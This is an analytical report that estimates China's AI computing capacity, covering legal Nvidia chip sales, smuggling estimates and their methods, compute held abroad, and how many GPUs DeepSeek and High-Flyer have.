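The mix of chips also affects how much computing power China acquired. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) also puts legal deliveries in 2024 at roughly one million Nvidia chips, but it says most were H800s and H20s, although the US had banned H800 exports to China in October 2023. If 100,000 of the chips had been H800s and the rest H20s, the H800s would have supplied over 40% of the computing power.

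### Permission to sell and actual deliveries

Since April 2025, the US government has twice allowed Nvidia to sell to China again, and both times far fewer chips arrived than the announcements suggested. In July 2025, Nvidia said it would receive licenses for the H20. The government wanted 15% of the proceeds, but a month later it still hadn't published a rule requiring this, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s that quarter if the political problems were solved, but left those sales out of its forecast.

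By then, China was also restricting the trade. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and the government barred state-funded data centers from using foreign AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million, according to a summary of the *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*. That is enough to buy little more than 4,000 chips, whereas Nvidia's range of $2 billion to $5 billion would have meant 175,000 to 440,000.

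The H200 matters more because each chip provides one H100e, nearly seven times as much as an H20. President Trump agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, and the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. In March, Huang said Nvidia had clearance from both governments and was restarting production, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). By May, the US had approved about ten Chinese companies. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* cites Reuters for a limit of 75,000 chips per company, while the Financial Times put it at up to 100,000. Counting licenses would have given an estimate of 750,000 to a million H200s in China, although Nvidia had reportedly delivered none by then.

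The delay was on the Chinese side. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, approves each purchase separately and wants companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. The first sizable deliveries came later in 2026, when TikTok's owner ByteDance and the internet company Tencent each received about 10,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. The article puts this at 2.5% of the 400,000 or more that China had approved for three companies in January, but the two deliveries together are about 5% of 400,000.

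Nvidia gave the first hard figure in November 2026, when interim chief executive Colette Kress said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. She said Nvidia was no longer shipping them but did not explain why, according to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*. Nvidia had assumed no compute revenue from Chinese data centers in its forecast for that quarter, so leaving China out of a forecast doesn't mean that sales will be zero.

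If the whole sum was for H200s at Epoch AI's 2025 prices for Hopper chips, it paid for between 80,000 and 109,000. Nvidia didn't say how much of the sum came from H200 sales, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Press reports account for fewer chips on the mainland. Reuters reported in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and that small quantities had arrived through intermediaries. Some of the chips Nvidia sold may be in Hong Kong, which Nvidia counts as part of China in its accounts.

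Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. At the same prices they would be worth around $15 billion, over six times what Nvidia booked that quarter, so most of them probably still belong to Nvidia. The Financial Times had earlier reported that Nvidia was holding about 500,000. Few of the chips in Hong Kong can be running, because 600,000 H200s and their servers would need about 750 megawatts, and all of Hong Kong's data centers have about 581.

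Whether to count this stockpile is the biggest open question about China's legal supply. Including the H200s that Nvidia has sold would raise the total from 440,000 H100e to somewhat over 500,000. Adding the 600,000 in Hong Kong would bring it to more than a million, though those chips aren't available to anyone in China yet.

China may next receive a much larger number of weaker chips. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, for over $35 billion. The orders total twice the number of H20s China bought. Epoch AI's model covers only Nvidia's flagship AI chips, so it would not count these cards unless Epoch AI adds them.

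### All the compute available to China

Legal purchases are a small part of the compute that Chinese companies can use. ChinaTalk estimates the total compute available to them at 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of compute | H100e | 90% interval | Confirmed by disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | about 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | part of H20 revenue |
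| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | individual cases only |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | sales of some smaller makers |
| Compute abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | GPU counts at a few sites |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | **none** |

The first three parts are inside China and add up to about 1.8 million H100e, or 64% of the total. The legal purchases include about 22,000 H100e from Nvidia's competitor AMD. They don't include any of the H200s, because ChinaTalk left out unconfirmed orders.

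ChinaTalk considers its estimate for Chinese chips fairly reliable because it can be derived from company reports. That is true for some of the smaller makers, but Huawei supplies 78% of the computing power in that row, and ChinaTalk takes its Huawei figures from Epoch AI, which relies on outside analysts. Some of the chips were also made outside China. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 2 million dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B, and that Huawei obtained them through shell companies.

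The interval for the total runs from the sum of the four lower limits to the sum of the four upper limits. The true total would be near either end only if all four estimates were far off in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the 90% interval would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. The wider range is still sensible, because the same analyst made similar judgments about smuggling and compute abroad and could have been too high or too low on both.

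A second ChinaTalk author, Nick Corvino, estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The two authors didn't compare their work until they had finished, so this is better evidence than two estimates based on the same leak. But estimates this uncertain would normally differ by more, so the close match is partly luck. ChinaTalk claims only to be right within an order of magnitude.

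A reader's comment on the article gives the nearest thing to an official figure. It cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 1e15 FLOP). That equals 1.6 million H100s if the speech referred to 16-bit arithmetic, about 12% below ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China, but 800,000 if it referred to 8-bit arithmetic, less than half of ChinaTalk's figure. It's unclear whether the government counted smuggled chips.

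### Chips and cloud compute abroad

Compute abroad is the largest part of ChinaTalk's total and has the least evidence behind it. The estimate starts from data centers that Chinese companies are known to use. The most important is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle, followed by Tencent and Alibaba projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk assigned each site a range, added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centers based partly on tender documents, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered sites. It then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and took the median. The four largest American cloud providers wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese companies.

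Ownership determines where these chips appear in Nvidia's accounts. Under the headquarters method, a chip that ByteDance buys and installs in Malaysia counts as revenue from China, but one it rents from Oracle counts as revenue from the United States. Adding compute abroad to a legal stock calculated from the headquarters figures would therefore count some chips twice. ChinaTalk mostly avoids double counting by tallying the A800, H800 and H20 separately, since Chinese companies had little reason to install slowed-down chips in countries where faster ones were available.

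ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use this compute for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel between China and the sites. This argument is unconvincing, since a training run needs fast connections between its chips, not between the chips and the engineers. A reader made the same objection and suggested that China's limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

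US rules issued on 16 November 2026 bar advanced American chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 to 62 billion in the following year. At the B300's price, and with about 84% of the money going to compute, that would buy 2 to 3 million H100e, two to three times ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese compute abroad. Many of those data centers presumably also serve other customers, so only part of that compute would have gone to Chinese companies. But if even half had, a single year's purchases would have matched or exceeded ChinaTalk's estimate.

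## How many Nvidia chips have been smuggled into China?

By the end of 2025, China had probably received smuggled Nvidia chips with the combined computing power of several hundred thousand H100s, roughly as much as it had bought legally. The public estimates agree on the order of magnitude, but most of the smuggling they include has never been detected. Guilty pleas and physical evidence cover only a small part of the estimated total.

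There are three main estimates. The first, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), estimates that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. ChinaTalk extended the count to the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the same period with a more detailed model. All three count only chips that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

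| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to "several hundred thousand" |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |

The CNAS paper gives its range only in words. ChinaTalk, which reused the estimate, puts the 90% interval at about 17,500 to 780,000 chips.

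In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist predicted a 50% chance that a concerted smuggling effort would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. Their later estimate for the same year is 11 times that number. They raised their estimate mainly because journalists had found brokers selling hundreds or thousands of chips at a time, including a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s.

### How much the estimates share

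ChinaTalk added its own estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025 to the CNAS median of 140,000 chips for 2024. It counted each of the 2024 chips as one H100e, although CNAS had assumed that about a third were older A100s. Epoch AI puts the CNAS estimate at about 103,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk also seems to have added the endpoints of the two intervals, since 17,500 plus 176,000 is 193,500, and 780,000 plus 565,000 is 1,345,000. As with its overall total for China's compute, this makes the combined interval too wide if the errors were independent. The interval would then be roughly 270,000 to 1.1 million.

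Epoch AI also used CNAS's ranges for the number of vendors in China and the number of chips each one sells. Both Epoch AI and ChinaTalk used a Financial Times report that smugglers had moved over $1 billion worth of chips in about three months of 2025. Both also used the US indictment of people linked to the server maker Supermicro, which alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

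The two totals for the end of 2025 are within a factor of 1.5, but they share so much evidence that their agreement is weak confirmation. A little over half of the gap comes from Epoch AI's higher chip count, and the rest comes from its assumption that a larger share of the chips were the faster Blackwells.

### Dividing by a guessed detection rate

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with diversion, in which a buyer outside China obtains chips through normal channels and sends them on to China. Epoch AI listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, leaving out those known to have failed. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for 252,000 H100e, one involving Supermicro's servers and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

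The calculation is then:

smuggled total = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Supermicro chips and between none and all of the chips missing at Megaspeed. Using the midpoint of each range gives a total of about 190,000 H100e across all cases. Epoch AI also assumes that about 80% of what is reported is accurate, which reduces the total to 153,000. The table shows that number divided by different detection rates.

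| Share of smuggling detected | Smuggled total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's median estimate for this half of the model is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The simple calculation comes close to all three numbers, so the detection rate alone could account for most of the uncertainty.

Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10 to 80% for that rate, with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10 to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The model probably uses the footnote's range, because 24.5 is the midpoint of 10 and 60 on a logarithmic scale. The choice of range mostly affects the low end of the estimated total, which is a quarter lower with 80% than with 60%.

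The median detection rate of about 25% is a guess, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI argues that investigators detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trade because catching one repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. But the true rate could easily be lower. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia when Grunewald and Fist wrote their paper. Selling the chips isn't illegal inside China, so vendors there have little to fear from the local police.

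Using a fixed detection rate also exaggerates the effect of each new case. At a 25% rate, a new allegation involving 100,000 H100e adds 320,000 to the total after the 80% adjustment. But finding such a large scheme also suggests that investigators are catching more of the smuggling, which should raise the detection rate. For example, leaving out the Megaspeed case would lower the total to about 430,000 H100e, while counting all of its missing chips would raise it to about 790,000.

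### Multiplying vendors by sales

The other half of Epoch AI's model starts inside China, with the vendors who sell smuggled chips to their final users:

smuggled total = vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share sold through vendors

For 2024, the model uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips, which multiply to about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle about 82% of smuggled chips, because some users arrange their own imports, which brings the total to about 144,000. The total would be about 9,500 chips using the bottom of both ranges and about 2.2 million using the top.

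News reports provide reasonable evidence for the number of vendors. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and contacted 25 of them, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. The number of chips per vendor is much less certain. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected imply an average of about 200 chips per vendor a year, or only 15,000 a year for 75 vendors. They used that average as the bottom of their range rather than the middle because journalists had also reported single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how many large sellers there are, and outsiders know little about them.

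Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for individual cards. Sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 GPUs in servers or 400 as cards. If the other sellers had as many, the total would be around 100,000 GPUs. The listings are good evidence that a market exists, but they are a poor guide to its size because the stock figures came from only one of the sites, some listings may be fake, and several sellers could be advertising the same chips.

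For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range to 20 to 200 vendors, and for the months after the H20 ban it allowed for the possibility that a single vendor could sell up to about 40,000 chips a year. The Financial Times had reported that one vendor, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. Epoch AI's conversion of the newspaper's $1 billion total into chips implies a price of about $42,000 each. At that price, Gate of the Era's sales come to 9,600 chips in three months, or 38,000 a year.

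The width of the final range also depends on whether vendors' sales rise and fall together. If each vendor's sales vary independently, high and low values mostly cancel out and the range becomes unrealistically narrow. If every vendor sells the same uncertain amount, nothing cancels out and the range becomes very wide. Epoch AI chose a middle option that combines a shock affecting the whole market with separate variation for each vendor.

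CNAS modeled a second route, in which smugglers set up real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, order large numbers of chips and send some of them to China. Grunewald and Fist assumed between one and ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99% of them. They put the chance that smugglers were using this route in 2024 at about 20%. That now looks too low, at least for 2025, because the two largest alleged cases both involve big buyers in Southeast Asia, one of them a cloud company. But they acknowledge that they focused on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail, which would tend to make their estimate too high.

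### Is the combined interval too narrow?

The resale half of Epoch AI's model gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. To combine the two halves, Epoch AI repeatedly drew a random value from each and averaged the two, giving more weight to diversion. A high value from one half is often offset by a lower value from the other, so the averages vary less than the individual draws. The top of the combined interval is 5.5 times the bottom, compared with about 9 times for diversion and 10 times for resale.

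This narrowing is justified only if the two halves are largely independent. The table compares three ways to combine them, using lognormal curves fitted to Epoch AI's published figures. The 60% weight on diversion in the first and third rows is an assumption.

| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average one draw from each half | 660,000 | 290,000–1.5 million |
| Treat the halves as two independent measurements | 600,000 | 270,000–1.3 million |
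| Choose one half at random for each draw | 590,000 | 190,000–1.9 million |

The first row almost exactly reproduces Epoch AI's result, so Epoch AI probably drew the two values independently. The second row shows that Epoch AI's interval would be wide enough if the halves were independent. But five cases appear in both halves, and the chips in the Financial Times report may have come partly from the alleged Supermicro scheme. The third row allows for this overlap by assuming that two estimates together are no more informative than one.

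That is too pessimistic, because the most uncertain inputs, the detection rate and sales per vendor, are separate guesses. A fair interval would therefore be somewhat wider than Epoch AI's, especially at the low end. Averaging also pushed the median up toward the resale estimate, even though the diversion estimate had more weight. Epoch AI attributes this to the long upper tails of both distributions.

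### What the Supermicro case shows

The alleged total could be too low, because investigators and journalists miss some smuggling, or too high, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI makes both points, yet calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000 H100e, slightly more than all the allegations combined. The diversion half of its model implies about a 20% chance that the total is below 300,000.

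In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Supermicro itself is not a defendant. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. They valued the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. They also allege in the indictment that "most of the servers" the company ordered for the defendants went to China.

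| Share that reached China | Value | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the spring 2025 shipments | $510 million | 16,000 | 29,000 |
| Half of all purchases | $1.25 billion | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| All purchases | $2.5 billion | 80,000 | 141,000 |

Epoch AI's conversion from dollars assumes that half of the chips were B200s. Extrapolating from the spring shipments would be a mistake because they began soon after the United States restricted the H20 and averaged about $170 million a week, seven times the company's average purchases over the two years.

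The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported that the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, one of the three defendants, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it isn't known to have established how many chips reached China. The other two defendants have not pleaded guilty, and one is a fugitive.

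Prosecutors also say that Sun and another broker set up thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse to pass a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers. If each dummy replaced a real server with eight GPUs, even 2,000 of them would account for 16,000 chips, as many as in the table's first row. The episode makes inspections weaker evidence that a buyer still has its chips.

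### Megaspeed's missing chips

The evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips is weaker. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI treats the difference of 50,000 chips, about 111,000 H100e, as the most that could have gone to China.

Some of the missing chips may have been in transit or storage, or may have arrived after Nvidia's count. More chips may also have been missing than the count showed, if anyone had staged dummy servers at these sites too. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* says Megaspeed rented much of its Nvidia hardware to Alibaba. Such rentals have generally been legal if the chips stayed outside China, so a Chinese customer isn't evidence of smuggling.

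US officials have been cautious in their claims about Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges in their joint statement on the case in November 2026, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Later that month, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't state that any diversion took place.

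Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025, it said inspections by BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia's trade ministry had found no evidence of illicit transfers (The Business Times, *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*). The ministry later replied that its visits were routine and had not cleared the company (The Business Times, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

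Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the firm publishes the results with serial numbers, the census would be a much better check on the 50,000 missing chips than anything available so far.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia says it insists that customers and partners follow the export rules, and that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit." Grunewald and Fist partly agree, because widespread smuggling could lead the United States to restrict sales to the countries the chips pass through. But they argue that chip companies have a legal incentive to know as little as possible about where their products end up, because exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations. Nvidia also gets paid for the chips before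 anyone diverts them, so smuggling can add to its revenue, at least in the short run.

Nvidia's inspections can also fail to stop smuggling. The order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. The broker rented space in a Malaysian data center to house the chips for a few weeks before they went to China.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but the New York Times reported that large shipments kept reaching Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary for another eight months. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* says the chips may have come from third parties or directly from Nvidia, which argues that it had the Commerce Department's permission. Permission to ship chips to Malaysia would not show that they stayed there.

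Nvidia's accounts don show how many chips were smuggled, because a diverted chip appears as an ordinary sale to a buyer in another country. Grunewald and Fist note that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, which seems far more than local demand would justify. This is weak evidence of smuggling, because the figure was based on billing addresses rather than where the chips went.

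### Have newer cases confirmed any estimate?

Cases reported since April 2026 confirm that smuggling continued on a large scale, but they don't support any one of the three estimates over the others. In November, Singapore charged another executive over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Epoch AI's list includes about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million for a case involving the company Aperia. If these are the same purchases and each server held eight GPUs, the true number would be about 7,300 chips, and Epoch AI's count would be about 1.4 times that.

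The likely reason is that Epoch AI divided the price of whole servers by $25,000, roughly the price of an H100 alone. The Supermicro count could have the same problem, because it works out to about $31,000 per chip, close to the average of Epoch AI's usual prices for an H100 and a B200. Reducing the count by the same proportion would lower its maximum from 141,000 to about 104,000 H100e. But Megaspeed's imports cost only about $34,000 per GPU, including the rest of the hardware, so the correction may be smaller.

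US authorities also arrested a man in California on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of chips, Tom's Hardware reported. At the Supermicro conversion rate, that would be about 17,000 H100e. If the shipments happened before the end of 2025, adding them to Epoch AI's list would raise the diversion estimate by about 54,000 H100e, or roughly a tenth.

Guilty pleas cover much less than any of these totals. A plea deal in another case on Epoch AI's list, involving the company Hao Global, indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. Adding the $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment brings the total to about 31,000 H100e, less than 5% of Epoch AI's median. Smuggling was therefore not negligible, but the pleas are consistent with a total of either 200,000 or 1.5 million.

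Physical evidence is even rarer. In November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data center to a Malaysian customer, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte had delivered the rack as a sample in late 2025 and identified it by its serial numbers. The rack amounts to only about 180 H100e, but the same method could measure the detection rate, the most uncertain number in Epoch AI's model. Investigators would need serial numbers from a representative sample of smuggled chips in China, and the detection rate would be the share that came from buyers already under suspicion.

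## How many GPUs does DeepSeek have?

Nobody outside DeepSeek has published a verified count of its GPUs. DeepSeek and its parent company have disclosed chips equivalent to a little over 5,000 H100s for early 2025. The best-known outside estimate for the same time, from SemiAnalysis, comes to about 28,000 H100 equivalents. The figure most people remember, 50,000 H100s, is probably a garbled version of that estimate.

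High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading, set up DeepSeek as a separate company in 2023. The two share chips, so most claims about how many chips DeepSeek has cover both companies. The claims also differ in what they include.

| Date | Who | Claim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | High-Flyer and DeepSeek | a cluster of about 10,000 A100s | disclosure |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek | 2,048 H800s for V3's training run | disclosure |
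| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang | about 50,000 H100s | allegation |
| January 2025 | SemiAnalysis | access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs of several types | analysts' estimate |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek | up to 2,224 H800s serving users | disclosure |
| June 2025 | a US official | "large volumes" of H100s | anonymous allegation |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek | 512 H800s for R1's reinforcement learning | disclosure |
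| December 2025 | The Information | several thousand smuggled Blackwells | anonymous report |
| February 2026 | a US official | a new model trained on Blackwells | anonymous allegation |
| November 2026 | Will DePue | traces of Blackwell chips in V4's weights | technical analysis |

### One run and a whole fleet

DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 chips for V3 and SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 can both be true, although many readers took the estimate as proof that DeepSeek had lied. The first figure is the number of chips used in one training run, which lasted about 54 days, and the second is an estimate of all the chips DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use. The run would have occupied 4% of those chips for less than two months, leaving the rest for experiments, trading and serving users. OpenAI, too, spent less than a tenth of its 2024 research compute budget on the final training runs of released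 models.

The V3 run doesn't support the larger number either. By DeepSeek's figures, V3 and R1, the reasoning model built on it, took about 2.9 million H800-hours in total. If that was a tenth of DeepSeek's research compute for a year, the total would be 29 million chip-hours, the output of about 3,400 chips running all year. DeepSeek trained other models in 2024, so it needed more than that, but it could have done its known research with far fewer than 50,000 GPUs.

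### Where the 50,000 came from

In January 2025, Alexandr Wang told CNBC that his "understanding is that DeepSeek has about fifty thousand H100s". He added that DeepSeek couldn't talk about them because of the US export controls, according to Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*. Wang gave no source.

Two months earlier, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had posted on social media that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper GPUs, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. Heise's *DeepSeek* suggests that Wang confused Hopper GPUs with H100s. This is the most likely explanation, and it would mean that both claims of 50,000 come from one source.

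A few days after the interview, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) gave a more detailed estimate in *DeepSeek Debates*. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs, but warned that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s. About 10,000 were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s. Heise gives the number of H20s as 30,000, which brings the total to 50,000. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the export controls.

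| Chip | Number | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 0.15 | 4,500 |
| **All Hopper chips** | **50,000** | | **24,500** |
| A100 | 10,000 | about 0.3 | 3,200 |
| **Total** | **60,000** | | **27,700** |

Even if SemiAnalysis was right about every chip, Wang's figure overstated the computing power of the Hopper chips by a factor of 2. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "orders for many more" H20s, which leaves it unclear how many had arrived, so the overstatement may have been larger. Without any H20s, the Hopper chips would come to 20,000 H100e, and Wang's figure would be too high by a factor of 2.5.

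"50,000 H100s" would be a fair description of this fleet for running models rather than training them. If each H20 counts as 1.2 H100s, in line with SemiAnalysis' comparison of the two chips, the 30,000 H20s would match 36,000 H100s, and the other 20,000 chips would bring the total to 56,000. But Wang was talking about the race to build the best models, so training capacity is the better comparison.

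SemiAnalysis didn't publish its evidence in the free part of the article, and the four round numbers look more like informed guesses than counts. The H20 and H800 figures are at least compatible with what is known about supply. Thirty thousand H20s would be about 3% of those Nvidia sold to China in 2024, and 10,000 H800s would be about 9% of all H800s sold there. US rules never allowed Nvidia to sell H100s to China without a license, and Heise describes the estimated 10,000 as coming from the gray market.

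Satellite images can't do much to settle the question because DeepSeek's sites would be smaller than the ones outsiders normally find. At the usual 1,450 watts of IT power per H100, 50,000 Hopper chips would need at most 73 megawatts, and SemiAnalysis says they are spread over several locations.

### Could High-Flyer have paid for it?

Patel and colleagues estimate DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million for running them. Heise reports that the $1.6 billion covers all 60,000 chips. Glenn Luk, an investor who writes about China's economy, objected that High-Flyer could not have paid for that many chips.

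The price itself is reasonable for that many chips. At Epoch AI's central prices, 20,000 H100s and H800s would cost $512 million and 30,000 H20s would cost $366 million. At an assumed $12,000 each, 10,000 A100s would add $120 million. In one breakdown of an H100 system, the complete server costs 38% more than its GPUs. Applying that markup to all the chips brings the total to about $1.4 billion. A premium for smuggled H100s could account for much of the rest of the price.

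High-Flyer's income is harder to pin down. Press reports in early 2025 usually put the assets it managed at about $8 billion, and its assets had been considerably larger in 2021. Hedge funds traditionally charge 2% of assets a year plus 20% of investment gains, so a rough formula is:

annual fees = 0.02 × assets + 0.2 × gains

Spending $1.6 billion on servers evenly from 2021 to 2024 would take $400 million a year. The fixed fee on $8 billion would bring in $160 million of that. To earn the other $240 million from its share of gains, High-Flyer would need gains of $1.2 billion a year, a 15% annual return, and it would have to spend all of its fees on servers. If the $944 million in running costs fell in the same four years, the required return would rise to about 30%.

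Luk's objection is therefore strong if DeepSeek owned the whole fleet and High-Flyer bought it out of fees, but weaker against smaller versions of the claim. Leaving out the H20s reduces the cost to about $870 million, which would require returns of under 4% a year on the same assumptions. SemiAnalysis was most confident about a still lower figure, more than $500 million over the company's history, which the fixed fee alone would cover. High-Flyer had already spent on this scale when it put 1 billion yuan (about $155 million) into the A100 cluster.

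The fund's owners may also have used their own trading profits or borrowed money, and "access" could include rented chips. SemiAnalysis says DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers, so rented chips are probably a small share of the total. SemiAnalysis isn't known to have replied to Luk. Nobody has published High-Flyer's accounts for those years, so the objection casts doubt on the $1.6 billion figure but doesn't disprove it.

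### What DeepSeek disclosed in 2025

DeepSeek gave no hardware figures when it released R1 in January 2025. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek withheld them because the amount of compute would reveal that it had more GPUs than it admitted. A revised paper on R1, published in *Nature* that September, reported that DeepSeek had used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing data took another 5,000 GPU-hours, bringing the total to 147,000. DeepSeek priced these at $2 an hour, for a total of $294,000.

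That is only 5% of the chip-hours for V3, on a quarter as many chips. If the figures are right, SemiAnalysis was wrong about what DeepSeek had to hide, at least for the final run. The paper was peer-reviewed, but reviewers don't inspect a company's GPU logs. The $294,000 excludes the cost of training V3, the model R1 is built on. Some headlines treated it as the full cost of a frontier model, the same mistake people had made with V3's $5.6 million.

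According to the supplementary material, DeepSeek also used A100s to prepare the experiments with a smaller model. This is consistent with a 2024 paper in which DeepSeek's engineers had described High-Flyer's cluster as containing 10,000 A100s.

DeepSeek had released more revealing figures in March 2025, in a description of the system that runs V3 and R1 for users. Over one day, the system used an average of about 227 servers and a peak of 278, each with eight H800s, for a total of 1,814 GPUs on average and 2,224 at the peak. DeepSeek wrote that it used "all nodes" for this service during the busy daytime hours and moved some of them to research and training at night.

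If "all nodes" meant all of DeepSeek's H800 servers, the company had about 2,200 H800s. This is close to the 2,048 used for V3 and less than a quarter of SemiAnalysis's estimate of 10,000. But DeepSeek may have meant only the nodes assigned to the service, and High-Flyer may have had others.

The same document weakens the claim about H20s. DeepSeek said that all of its V3 and R1 services ran on H800s. The H20 is better suited to running them, and it was still legal to buy in March 2025, so DeepSeek had no obvious reason to hide using it. A company with 30,000 H20s in operation would probably have used them when demand for its app peaked. Either most of the H20s hadn't arrived or DeepSeek was using them for something else.

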